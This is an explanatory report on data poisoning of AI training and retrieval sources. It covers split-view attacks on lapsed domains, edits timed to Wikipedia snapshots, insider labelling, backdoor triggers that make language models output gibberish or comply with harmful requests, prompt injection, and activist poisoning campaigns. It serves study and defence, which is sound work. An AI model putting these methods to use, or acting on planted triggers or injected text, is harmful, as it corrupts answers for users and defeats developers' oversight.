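# Data poisoning of AI training and retrieval sources in commercial and military use

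## What data poisoning is and where AI systems take in outside data

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering data that an AI system learns from or looks up, in order to change the system's output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks on AI issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known attack to 2006. It targeted software that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

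Someone can add a false listing to an online map by registering a locksmith at an address where no locksmith works. The map company stores the entry alongside millions of others. When a person locked out of a flat searches for a locksmith, the software looks for nearby records that match the word and returns the false listing, and the person calls the number on it. The software has worked correctly, but the record it found is false.

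An attacker can deliberately label a photograph of an armoured personnel carrier "lorry" and add it to a collection of training data, the examples from which a training program sets a model's internal numbers, or parameters. The program runs each picture through the model, compares the model's guess with the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the next guess is closer to the label. One bad label among thousands has very little effect. With enough bad labels on the same type of vehicle, the finished model misidentifies carriers as lorries, and an analyst who uses it to count armoured vehicles in a drone image gets too low a number without ever having seen the mislabelled photographs.

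The map is much easier to repair than the model. Deleting the false record stops the false answer from the next search onward. Deleting the photographs does not change a model that has already trained on them, so someone has to retrain the model or fix it another way. The map is also easier to check against the ground truth (the real state of affairs), because anyone can walk to the listed address, while the vehicles may be somewhere the analyst cannot reach.

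Specialists disagree about whether the map case counts as data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues keep the term for attacks on training, and so does *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, a survey from August 2026. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, gives the training-only definition in its chapter on definitions, but the definition in its summary also covers "upstream knowledge repositories". The narrow usage is partly inherited. According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), by Fendley and colleagues, the field took its vocabulary from work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, and that vocabulary fits text-generating models badly. The wider sense is more useful for tracing how a false entry reaches an answer, because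 the person who plants the entry does much the same work whether it is used in training or retrieval, and often cannot tell whether a web page will end up in a training set, a search index or both.

### Where outside data enters

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns general patterns from a very large body of text or images. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a language model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to make the best use of its computing budget. No company writes that much text itself, so developers collect it from the web, and none reads all of it. In principle, anyone who can publish or edit a page that the collecting software visits can therefore put content into the pretraining data. Many published datasets are lists of links to content on other people's servers, so whoever controls a linked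 web address can do the same. Few developers publish key details of their sources, which makes it hard for outsiders to check provenance, the record of where an item came from and who has changed it.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset to suit the model to a task or style of answering. The data includes example answers written by people and ratings in which people compare answers. Fewer people handle this data: employees, contractors who label it, users whose ratings the company keeps, and suppliers of ready-made datasets. Hershkovitz argues that these datasets are easier to influence because they are narrow, which seems right, since each entry makes up a larger share of the data. The same memorandum describes attacks on the training stages of deployed language models as still largely theoretical.

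Many systems also look up outside data after training has ended. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages that match the user's question in a store of documents or records, called the retrieval corpus, and gives them to the language model along with the question. The model can then draw on those passages in its answer. An operator can change the information the system uses without retraining the model, and so can an attacker who gets a document into the corpus. Who can do this depends on the corpus. Anyone with a website can add documents to the open web, while a company's internal store can take in documents from staff and from any outsider whose emails, complaints or uploaded files the company indexes. Online maps are an older system that works in a similar way, but they look up records instead of documents and often use no language model.

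Stored memory is newer, and Vassilev and colleagues mention it only in passing, as a feature that an agent may have. An agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out actions over several steps, using tools such as a web browser. The software saves notes from one session and loads them into later ones. Users write to this memory by using the system. If the software also saves notes on web pages and emails the agent has read, the people who wrote them can write to the memory indirectly, and a false note may stay there long after the page it came from has gone.

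Live data feeds supply current information such as vehicle positions, prices, sensor readings and user reports. A system may use a feed to produce an immediate answer, as when phone movements are used to make a traffic map, or to train the next version of its model. The real-world poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe all involve systems that retrain on incoming data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, updated itself from its conversations on Twitter. Google's spam filter kept learning from incoming mail. VirusTotal, a service for analysing suspicious files, took in samples that people submitted through a virus-sharing platform. Each service depended on outside contributions, so strangers could add to its data. The problem is less obvious in industrial plants, where operators often retrain attack detectors on readings from running machinery because normal readings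 drift over the years. An intruder who controls a sensor during retraining can cause the detector to treat signs of an attack as normal.

Some systems merge several feeds into one record or estimate, a step called data fusion. How much one false report changes the result depends on how the software weights its sources and whether those sources are independent.

### What attackers want, know and control

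The crudest aim is to make a system worse at everything. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning, because it can leave the system too unreliable to use. In the early attack on spam filters, the attacker sends spam full of words common in ordinary mail. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and begins to block messages that people want. Developers can usually notice this damage because the model's scores on standard tests fall.

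Most of the cases that matter for maps and military images are targeted poisoning, in which the attacker tries to cause one chosen wrong output and leave everything else intact. The simplest method is label flipping, as with the carrier labelled "lorry". An attacker who cannot change the labels may instead make small changes to the pictures and leave the correct labels in place. Vassilev and colleagues call this clean-label poisoning and regard it as the more realistic assumption where someone else does the labelling. The target can also be a whole group. Hershkovitz imagines a model for detecting online radicalisation that performs normally on most people but keeps marking posts from one minority as high-risk.

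A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. Hershkovitz's example is a security camera that classifies any object with a certain small sticker as safe. In a language model, the trigger may be a word or phrase, and the planted behaviour may be to drop the developer's restrictions on the model's answers. Without the trigger the model behaves as it should, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor. But the attacker must control both the training data, to plant the behaviour, and the input, to present the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other class of attack in the literature requires control of both.

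Researchers measure the size of these attacks by the poison rate and their effect by the attack success rate. The poison rate is the share of a dataset that the attacker controls. It is easy to confuse with the number of poisoned items, but a hundred false photographs are 1 per cent of a set of ten thousand and only 0.001 per cent of a set of ten million. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the system gives the output the attacker wanted.

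Attackers also differ in what they know. In the NIST taxonomy, a white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its settings. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that this is a very strong assumption but defend it as a way to test the worst case. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send the system queries and read the replies. A grey-box attacker falls in between. One who knows the design but not the parameters, for instance, can build a substitute model, craft poisoned examples against it and hope they work on the real one. Whoever created the false locksmith only needs to know where the map company gets its listings.

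What an attacker can change is a separate matter from knowledge, and here the taxonomy gives different lists for different systems. For predictive systems, which classify or estimate, it names:

- part of the training data
- the labels on that data (or the lack of control over them)
- the inputs that the finished model receives
- the model's parameters
- the source code of the learning program
- access to the model through queries

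For generative systems, which produce text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add "resource control", the ability to alter documents or web pages that the model will read while in use. Data poisoning in the wide sense requires only control of training data or of such resources. An attacker who changes the parameters directly, for example by tampering with a ready-made model and offering it for others to build on, commits model poisoning, and inspecting the training data downstream will not reveal it.

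### Prompt injection and evasion

Prompt injection is text that a model reads while working and wrongly follows as an instruction. It works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, with no reliable marker to separate them. If a planted web page gives false opening hours for a restaurant and a chatbot repeats them, the retrieval corpus has been poisoned. It is prompt injection if the page contains a hidden line telling the chatbot to recommend a competitor. Vassilev and colleagues classify both as "indirect prompt injection" because the attacker controls something the model reads in each case, and a single document can do both.

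The distinction is still worth keeping because the defences differ. Those listed in the NIST taxonomy include filtering instructions out of outside material and training models to trust some parts of their input more than others. A filter for instructions does not catch a false opening time, because a false opening time contains no instruction.

An evasion attack fools a finished model with a crafted input and leaves its data unchanged. Draping a tank so that a classifier takes it for a lorry is evasion. It would be poisoning to photograph the tank, label the picture "lorry" and slip it into the training set. An attacker using evasion has to drape every tank, whereas poisoning affects the model wherever it is used. Writing for military readers in 2025 on The Forge, a website of the Australian Department of Defence, Shaza Arif likewise says that poisoning happens in training, while evasion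 manipulates a model without altering its training data.

Other military writing has blurred the distinction between poisoning and evasion. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute in 2022 explains poisoning well enough, using a backdoor scenario that students at Texas A&M University investigated. An attacker hides a pixel pattern in some of the stop-sign pictures used to train a self-driving car and later puts the pattern on a real speed-limit sign, which makes the car brake on the highway. But as evidence that "the problem of data poisoning is not theoretical", the article cites two cases of evasion, a turtle that Google's AI took for a rifle and a Tesla that a Chinese firm steered towards oncoming traffic.

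The turtle came from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), by Athalye and colleagues, who started with a standard image classifier that was already trained. They used repeated optimisation to find a surface texture for a virtual turtle that would keep fooling the classifier across many viewpoints and lighting conditions, then 3D-printed the turtle. They did this without adding pictures to the training data or changing any labels. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reviews the work under the heading of adversarial examples, the usual name for the crafted inputs of an evasion attack.

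Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes an attack on a Model S with its lane-recognition software already installed. The researchers misled the car into the wrong lane by making minor changes to the road, without breaking into its computer. In a separate demonstration, they used conventional hacking to break in and turn the steering wheel with a gamepad. Vassilev and colleagues likewise list vehicles swerving into opposing lanes among the effects of altered input images.

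The Naval Institute article recommends buying data only from trusted vendors or collecting it in-house, not sharing one dataset among several projects, and hiding from the enemy how the data is collected. These are sensible defenses against poisoning, but they would not have prevented the turtle and Tesla errors, because a model trained on flawless data can still misread a crafted input. Counting those two cases as poisoning also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since without them the article names no instance of poisoning outside research. Tay, the spam filter and VirusTotal would have been better examples, though none of them is military, and Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training.

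The article focuses on what the military literature calls a peer adversary, a rival state with military and intelligence means comparable to one's own. Such a state might attack an autonomous weapon or a decision-support system, which is software that gathers data and suggests assessments, targets or plans to the people who decide. An officer can reject a poisoned suggestion, but Arif points out that commanders want these systems for their speed, which every human check reduces.

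## How false entries get into large datasets built from many sources

Most research on data poisoning does not examine how an attacker gains control of training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) notes that hundreds of papers assume the attacker can already change the dataset, then measure the damage or test a defence. The study gave the first practical demonstration that an outsider with little money could get chosen content into datasets in real use, although the researchers did not poison any.

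### Pages that crawlers collect

The simplest method is to publish a page and wait. Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for datasets and search engines, will probably visit it at some point, but the attacker does not know when, whether the developer's filters will keep the text, or which model will train on it. Posting more material over a longer period offsets some of this uncertainty. Hershkovitz imagines a foreign state manipulating forum posts for months, so that a model of public mood built on scraped posts underestimates hostility in certain regions.

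In 2026 some website owners began to use this route against the AI companies themselves. Website owners have a commercial reason to resent crawlers, because sites lose traffic and revenue when AI tools take their content without sending readers back (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Crawlers Are Reshaping The Web, Threatening Quality Of Online Information*, 2026). The people behind Poison Fountain, a project that began that January, believe that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and their website states that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that participating site owners hide links in their pages, and that crawlers following these links receive a practically endless supply of computer code with logic errors and other bugs.

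This is availability poisoning, an attempt to make models worse in general, so it requires a large amount of material. Landymore thinks it is unclear how many sites will join or whether AI companies will be able to filter the material out. Filtering looks feasible if many sites serve text from the same source, because a developer who recognises the source can delete all of its text at once.

Other groups write their falsehoods by hand. A Reddit community devoted to data poisoning gathered 46,000 followers between January and August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Such groups present false stories as first-person accounts, a kind of text AI companies particularly want from Reddit. AdNews credits them with getting DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that President Donald Trump had died of rabies. In *Everything is not okay with DuckDuckGo and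 its AI*, Mirchandani (2026) also described DuckDuckGo's assistant repeating a fabricated story and blamed coordinated misinformation.

That is weak evidence of damage to training, because a search assistant can take a false story from a page it has just looked up. If the movement did succeed in corrupting training, it would harm not only the AI companies but everyone who used the model, because they would get worse answers. *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (TechRadar, 2026) warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) grants that the systems are easy to fool. As late as February, Google's AI Overviews described a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath that wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. But Wilkowski finds it hard to regard such tricks as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

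Some site owners may only want to keep their own text out of the datasets. The Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio and the Copenhagen type foundry Playtype have built a free font that leaves crawlers with gibberish, as TechSpot reported in *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* (2026). A font determines which shape the browser draws for each stored character, so in principle scrambled characters can still appear on the screen as readable words. The gibberish adds no specific false claim to a dataset, and a filter for unreadable text would remove it.

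### Lapsed domains

An attacker has a more reliable way to insert false entries when a dataset is published as a list of links. LAION-5B, for example, pairs the web addresses of five billion images with captions, and the images would fill several hundred terabytes. For reasons of storage, privacy or copyright, the maintainers of such datasets leave each user to download the images.

When the holder of a domain name fails to renew it, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures from the addresses in a dataset's published list, while the list itself does not change. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because later users receive pictures other than those the maintainer saw.

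"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" reports a 2022 check of every domain in ten datasets to find which had expired and were for sale. In LAION-400M, a set of 408 million pictures, 0.71 per cent of the data was on expired domains. An attacker need not buy all of these and can start with cheap domains that host many pictures. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 per cent of each dataset, or about 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M.

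Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed, but new ones were also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M was released, 30 August 2022, an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1 per cent of its pictures for less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the domains collected earliest had already expired.

The buyer of a domain cannot change the captions, but can still carry out a precise attack by picking domains whose captions already contain the word the attack needs. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M and found that swapping 1,000 pictures was enough to make a model misclassify the chosen image in 60 per cent of cases.

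The attack reaches only people who download the pictures after the attacker buys the domains. To count such downloads, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset, logged every request and replied with a "not found" message. They counted a download only when requests for at least 90 per cent of the pictures they controlled in that dataset came from a single internet address and other conditions were met. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

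The researchers also checked whether anyone had already attacked these datasets. In CC3M, for which they still had the original pictures, only one domain with more than ten pictures had both changed owners and begun to serve visibly different content, which was advertising. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M, but that search was less thorough. About 175 million pictures had changed in some way, and the researchers examined only a few thousand of the more than four million domains with changes, so they could have missed a small attack.

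### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

Developers generally train models on snapshots of Wikipedia, which are full copies that its operators publish on a schedule. For the English edition, copying begins on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Volunteers undo most vandalism on the site quickly, often within minutes, but a false sentence that is live when the copying software reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for an edit timed to be live at that moment.

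An attacker can time the edit because the software copies articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so earlier snapshots show roughly when it will reach each one. Most of the researchers' predictions were right to within about half an hour. They also found that, over 18 months of edits, volunteers made about 32 per cent of their reversions more than an hour after the bad edit. From these two results, they estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5 per cent of the articles in an English snapshot. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2. Smaller editions tend to be more exposed because copying them takes less time and the pace varies less. Multilingual datasets also rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do.

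The figure of 6.5 per cent is an estimate of the share of Wikipedia articles an attacker could poison. Carlini and colleagues edited no articles, and they expected account blocks and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker below that figure. Hershkovitz writes that attackers can poison 6 to 7 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, with "measurable contamination of major training corpora", and presents the Wikipedia and LAION work among real-world cases. But a false sentence makes up only a small part of an article's tokens, and the study did not contaminate any corpus. An attacker with one particular lie to plant may need only one article, and can edit it again each time a volunteer restores it.

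### What the maintainers changed

The standard remedy for lapsed domains is for the maintainer to publish a cryptographic hash of every original picture. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. The download program can then discard any picture that no longer matches its hash. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes. The researchers also added the check as an option to img2dataset, the most popular download program.

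The check also discards a lot of good data. CC3M had 3.3 million pictures in 2018. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Ordinary changes such as resizing or recompression alter the hash, so anyone who insists on the check trains on about a third of the dataset. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional for this reason. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, included no hashes.

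The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked them. The reply is fair on security grounds, since an old weakness that nobody has fixed is still a weakness. But the reviewers were right that the problem lies in missing protections, which developers knew how to add and had reasons to leave out.

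For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot so that it could include trusted editors' corrections. They calculated that a one-day delay would catch 90 per cent of the bad edits, compared with 50 per cent for a five-minute delay. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind the encyclopedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper records no change to the snapshots.

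Later accounts have added little evidence that anyone has used either method. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, lists the lapsed-domain attack as an exercise, according to the copy on PromptRiskDB. Hershkovitz's memorandum of April 2026 still treats both methods as open threats. Its evidence that states have manipulated Wikipedia concerns systematic pro-Kremlin editing, including content from the Pravda network of websites, rather than either method.

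### Labelling staff and insiders

An employee, a contractor or an intruder on the company's network can add a few examples or alter existing ones directly, without needing a lapsed domain or good timing. Crowdsourcing platforms give some of this access to strangers, who label pictures or text for small payments. Tomlinson, Patterson and Torrance point out in *Turning Fake Data into Fake News* that these workers also handle unusual cases that confuse a model after its release. Their answers go into later training, so a dishonest worker may have more than one chance to introduce false data.

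A common precaution is to give each item to several people and keep the majority answer. This works well when attackers are scattered among the workers. Suppose that 5 per cent of workers are colluding and the platform assigns three workers to each picture at random. A false label wins only if at least two of the three are attackers, which happens for about 0.7 per cent of pictures. But if workers can choose what they label, two attackers can pick the same picture every time and outvote the honest worker. Hershkovitz notes that attackers who mix accurate labels with false ones are particularly hard to detect.

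Hershkovitz also cites research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowdsourcing platform, in which 25 to 35 per cent of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. This is poor evidence about poisoning, as Hershkovitz partly concedes by noting that such workers are not necessarily malicious. Careless errors push a model in different directions, and Carlini and colleagues cite studies in which models tolerated large amounts of random mislabelling. A much smaller number of coordinated errors can do more harm because they all push the model the same way.

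### User feedback and the Tay chatbot

Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learnt from its conversations on Twitter, is the standard example of poisoning by users. Some users coordinated to feed it abuse, and within 24 hours of its release Tay was posting offensive messages and Microsoft took it down. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's article *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability.

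Many retellings overstate how much is known about the vulnerability in Tay. Peter Lee, the Microsoft executive who wrote the apology, did not explain how the attack worked, PCWorld reported. Many people believed that users told Tay to "repeat after me", and that it both repeated the phrase and added it to its vocabulary. The attack was data poisoning only to the extent that Tay kept such phrases and used them later with other people. If Tay merely repeated them on command, its data was unaffected. It is unclear from Lee's account how many of the offensive tweets came about in each way.

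In either case, Microsoft had left almost no time between a stranger's message and its effect. A company that collects ratings for weeks before training its next model has time to look for groups of accounts that behave alike and remove them, but it still has to tell an organised campaign from a large number of users who happen to agree.

### Public datasets and models

Developers also download datasets and models from public repositories such as Hugging Face, where outsiders can upload their own. In an exercise called PoisonGPT, researchers uploaded a doctored language model under a name very similar to a genuine model's. The altered model worked about as well as the original, which made the tampering hard to detect. According to PromptRiskDB, Hugging Face disabled the repository after the researchers disclosed the exercise, but by then users could have unknowingly downloaded the model and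 built it into their applications.

Companies' own storage is another target. Trend Micro, a security company, reported in 2025 that it had found 1,453 AI models in container registries, which are online stores of packaged software, and that attackers could exploit weaknesses in them. It also submitted a case to MITRE ATLAS that it says is based on a real data poisoning attack on a cloud-hosted model. Trend Micro sells protection against such attacks, so its general warnings deserve some caution, but a specific case is stronger evidence than a hypothetical one. Attackers can also mislead coding agents by poisoning code repositories.

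Reusing datasets can spread a false entry further than its author may have planned. Carlini and colleagues noticed that people seldom download the billion-picture LAION datasets whole. Many use smaller sets instead, such as LAION-Aesthetics and the Public Multimodal Dataset, whose makers drew almost all of the pictures from LAION-2B-en. A developer who merges several of these smaller sets still gets pictures that come largely from LAION-2B-en.

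### Why merging sources does not remove a lie

Drawing on many sources generally limits the effect of honest mistakes in a dataset, because they tend to fall on both sides of the truth and partly cancel out. An attacker chooses the error, so there is no reason to expect it to cancel out.

Suppose five databases give the position of a radio mast in metres along a road. Four correctly give 100 and one gives a false value of 200. The mean is (4 × 100 + 200) / 5 = 120, so the false entry moves the estimate by 20 metres. A false entry of 600 would move the mean to 200. The median, the middle value when the five are sorted, stays at 100 in both cases. An attacker would have to falsify the entries in three of the five databases to move it.

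That protection disappears if the databases are not independent. If three of the five copy their positions from one directory, an attacker can change a single entry there to 200, and the five values become 100, 100, 200, 200 and 200. The median is then 200 and the mean 160. Software that discards values far from the majority makes the error worse, because it removes the two correct values.

Adding sources does not help if the new ones copy the same directory. With two more such databases, five out of seven are wrong, and the false position looks better supported than before. Weighting each database by its past accuracy may not help either, since all the copies will have had a good record until someone changed the directory.

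Counting the directory only once does help. The values are then 200, 100 and 100, and the median returns to 100. But this requires knowing who copied from whom, and a database may not list the sources of its entries. Shared mistakes are a useful clue. If three databases misspell the same street name in the same way, they probably have a common origin. Agreement on correct facts is only weak evidence of a common origin, because independent sources agree on those too.

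Hershkovitz notes that blogs, open repositories and academic wikis often mirror Wikipedia's text, so crawlers treat repetition as confirmation. Developers ordinarily remove duplicates when preparing a training set, as Tomlinson and colleagues explain, but reworded copies can slip through. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers might trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. That would make poisoning harder for an attacker who has to take over the websites one at a time, but it would do much less against someone who alters a page that the other websites copy.

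## How poisoned training data changes a model, and how much is needed

A false entry in a training set matters only if training on it shifts the model's parameters enough to change an output. The attacker can influence the parameters only by choosing some of the data. The developer's training program then finds the parameters that best fit the whole set, including the false entries.

### The attacker's problem as a formula

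Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, treat this as one optimisation problem nested inside another. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, the attacker tries to

choose P to maximise W(V, θ(P)),

where θ(P) is the θ that minimises L(C ∪ P, θ).

- C is the clean training data, P is the set of poisoned examples, and C ∪ P is the two combined.
- θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters.
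- L is the developer's loss, a number that rises as the model fits the training data worse. Training is a search for the θ that makes L as small as possible.
- θ(P) is the result of that search when the attacker has added P.
- W is the attacker's score for the resulting model, and V is a set of clean examples on which the attacker measures it.

An attacker who wants the model to perform badly overall sets W to the average error over all of V, while one who wants a particular mistake counts only the cases they want the model to get wrong.

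The nested problem takes a lot of computation to solve, because the attacker has to retrain the model to see what a change in P does. Jagielski and colleagues adjusted one poisoned example at a time in the direction that most increased W, retraining as they went. This took between five and seven minutes on a small set of house prices. A large language model would have to be fully trained many times, so most researchers instead write poison that seems likely to work and measure how much of it they need. Their figures apply to the particular attacks they tested, and a better attack might need less.

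A very small model illustrates both levels. Suppose a program learns a single number, the usual weekly dose of a drug, by minimising the average squared error over past records. That number is the mean. With 96 genuine records of 30 mg and 4 false ones of 100 mg, the program learns (96 × 30 + 4 × 100) / 100 = 32.8 mg. With 9,996 genuine records and the same 4 false ones, it learns 30.03 mg. The attacker's best P is the highest dose that the database accepts, and the damage depends on the share of false records, because each genuine record moves the mean back towards 30 mg.

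### Wrong labels, crafted examples and triggers

The simplest way to fill P is with wrongly labelled examples. A carrier labelled "lorry" increases the loss, and training reduces it by moving the boundary between the two classes. The correctly labelled carriers in C counteract this shift. Anyone who looks at the poisoned picture can also see that its label is wrong.

Clean-label poisoning avoids that risk. The attacker might take a picture of a lorry and alter it faintly so that the numbers the model computes from it resemble those for one particular carrier. Training the model to classify the altered picture as a lorry then makes it more likely to classify that carrier as a lorry too. The reviewer sees only a correctly labelled lorry. This method takes more effort, because the alteration depends on how the model, or a similar one, processes pictures.

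With a backdoor, the poisoned examples contain the trigger, and W rewards the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present and normal behaviour when it is absent. These two aims hardly conflict, because a model can fit both C and P by learning an extra rule for inputs that contain the trigger. Wrong labels without a trigger force training to compromise between C and P.

### Warfarin doses

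Warfarin is a blood thinner with a narrow range of safe doses. Jagielski and colleagues trained linear regression models, which predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs, to estimate a patient's weekly dose from personal details, genes and other medicines. They drew 1,400 records from a set of 5,700 patients and trained the models on a third of those records.

At a poison rate of 20 per cent, in one common type of regression, the predicted dose changed by at least 93 per cent for three-quarters of patients, at least 139 per cent for half and at least 359 per cent for a tenth. (Some of these figures appear as averages in the paper's text, but they come from a table of quantiles.) An increase of 139 per cent would raise a dose of 30 mg a week to about 72 mg. At a poison rate of 8 per cent, the dose changed by at least 75 per cent for half of the patients.

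Nobody gave these doses to patients, and a doctor or pharmacist would probably question many of them. The assumption that one record in five is false also favours the attacker. Smaller errors are in some ways more worrying because they look like ordinary variation between patients. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) also studied warfarin dosing and found that poisoning 2 per cent of the training data could reduce the number of patients receiving an acceptable dose by up to 22 per cent.

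The attacker in the main test knew the training data and the algorithm, but this knowledge didn't matter much. Jagielski and colleagues' strongest attack did at least as much damage to the warfarin models when they built it from a substitute set of patients. The attacker's choice of records for measuring W mattered more. On the house-price data, one attack caused about seven times as much error when the attacker measured W on separate records instead of the training records. All the attacks did less harm on a loan dataset, which a linear model fitted badly even before poisoning.

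### 250 documents

Researchers kept measuring poison as a share of the training data when they studied language models, and in earlier work on pretraining they assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the next study. Few attackers could get that much text into a dataset, so large models looked fairly safe.

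Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times.

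Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The aim was to train a model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To test this, Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the continuations. An increase of 50 was enough to indicate noticeably damaged writing.

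The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard dataset and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

Charts published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. With 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model had the largest poisoned share, but its perplexity rose latest and increased by only about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the larger models. The timing of the backdoor is stronger evidence. In the two largest models, it began to work after training had reached about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the dataset held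 250 or 500. This is also consistent with the failure of the runs with only 100.

Souly and colleagues then tested a wider range of poison rates, from 0.1 to 5 per cent, on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They continued training from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, taken halfway through its original training, using mixtures of clean and poisoned text. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Runs that had covered the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the poison rate. Starting from an earlier or later checkpoint made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

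Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. In one test, the trigger caused Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. The attack required almost the same number of poisoned examples when the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In another test, the researchers used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the switch to German in GPT-3.5-turbo. The attack success rate passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The share of poisoned examples needed therefore fell from at least 5 per cent in the smallest dataset to less than 0.1 per cent in the largest.

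The number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant across dataset sizes in these results, but it also depends on how the model is trained. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to the GPT-3.5-turbo data implies that increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed by only about five. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, had a much larger effect. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number needed from 20 to 90. Developers choose learning rates for reasons unrelated to poisoning, and an attacker usually does not know them.

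### Why the number mattered more than the share

The drug-dose program can illustrate the difference if it has a second number to learn, which it adds to the dose only when a record contains a certain code. None of the genuine records contains the code, so none of them affects the second number. If the 4 false records all contain the code and give a dose of 100 mg, the program fits every record exactly by learning a usual dose of 30 mg and an addition of 70 mg. It learns the same two numbers whether there are 96 genuine records or 96 million.

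A rare trigger in a language model probably works in much the same way, because the clean text contains almost nothing to contradict the planted rule. One false record would be enough in the toy example, but a real model changes only slightly at each training step and needs repeated exposure. Souly and colleagues found that putting more poisoned examples into each step raised the total number needed, and they suggest the attack depends on how many successive steps include some poison. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may cancel out the dilution from the extra clean text.

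The share of training data that is poisoned still matters when the aim is to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. This rise roughly followed the power law Δ ≈ k × ε^a, where ε is the poison rate and k and a are constants fitted to the results.

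They prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, the exponent a should equal 2. A clean model sits at the bottom of its loss curve, where the curve is flat, so a small shift in the parameters does little harm and a shift twice as large does four times as much. A poison rate of one in a million would then do a millionth of the harm of one in a thousand. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and the stage of training. Halder and colleagues suggest this may be because a training method that gives more influence to rare but informative examples also gives more to the poison. With either the predicted or the measured exponents, 250 documents would barely affect the general quality of a model trained on billions. A project such as Poison Fountain therefore has to supply more bad text as training sets grow.

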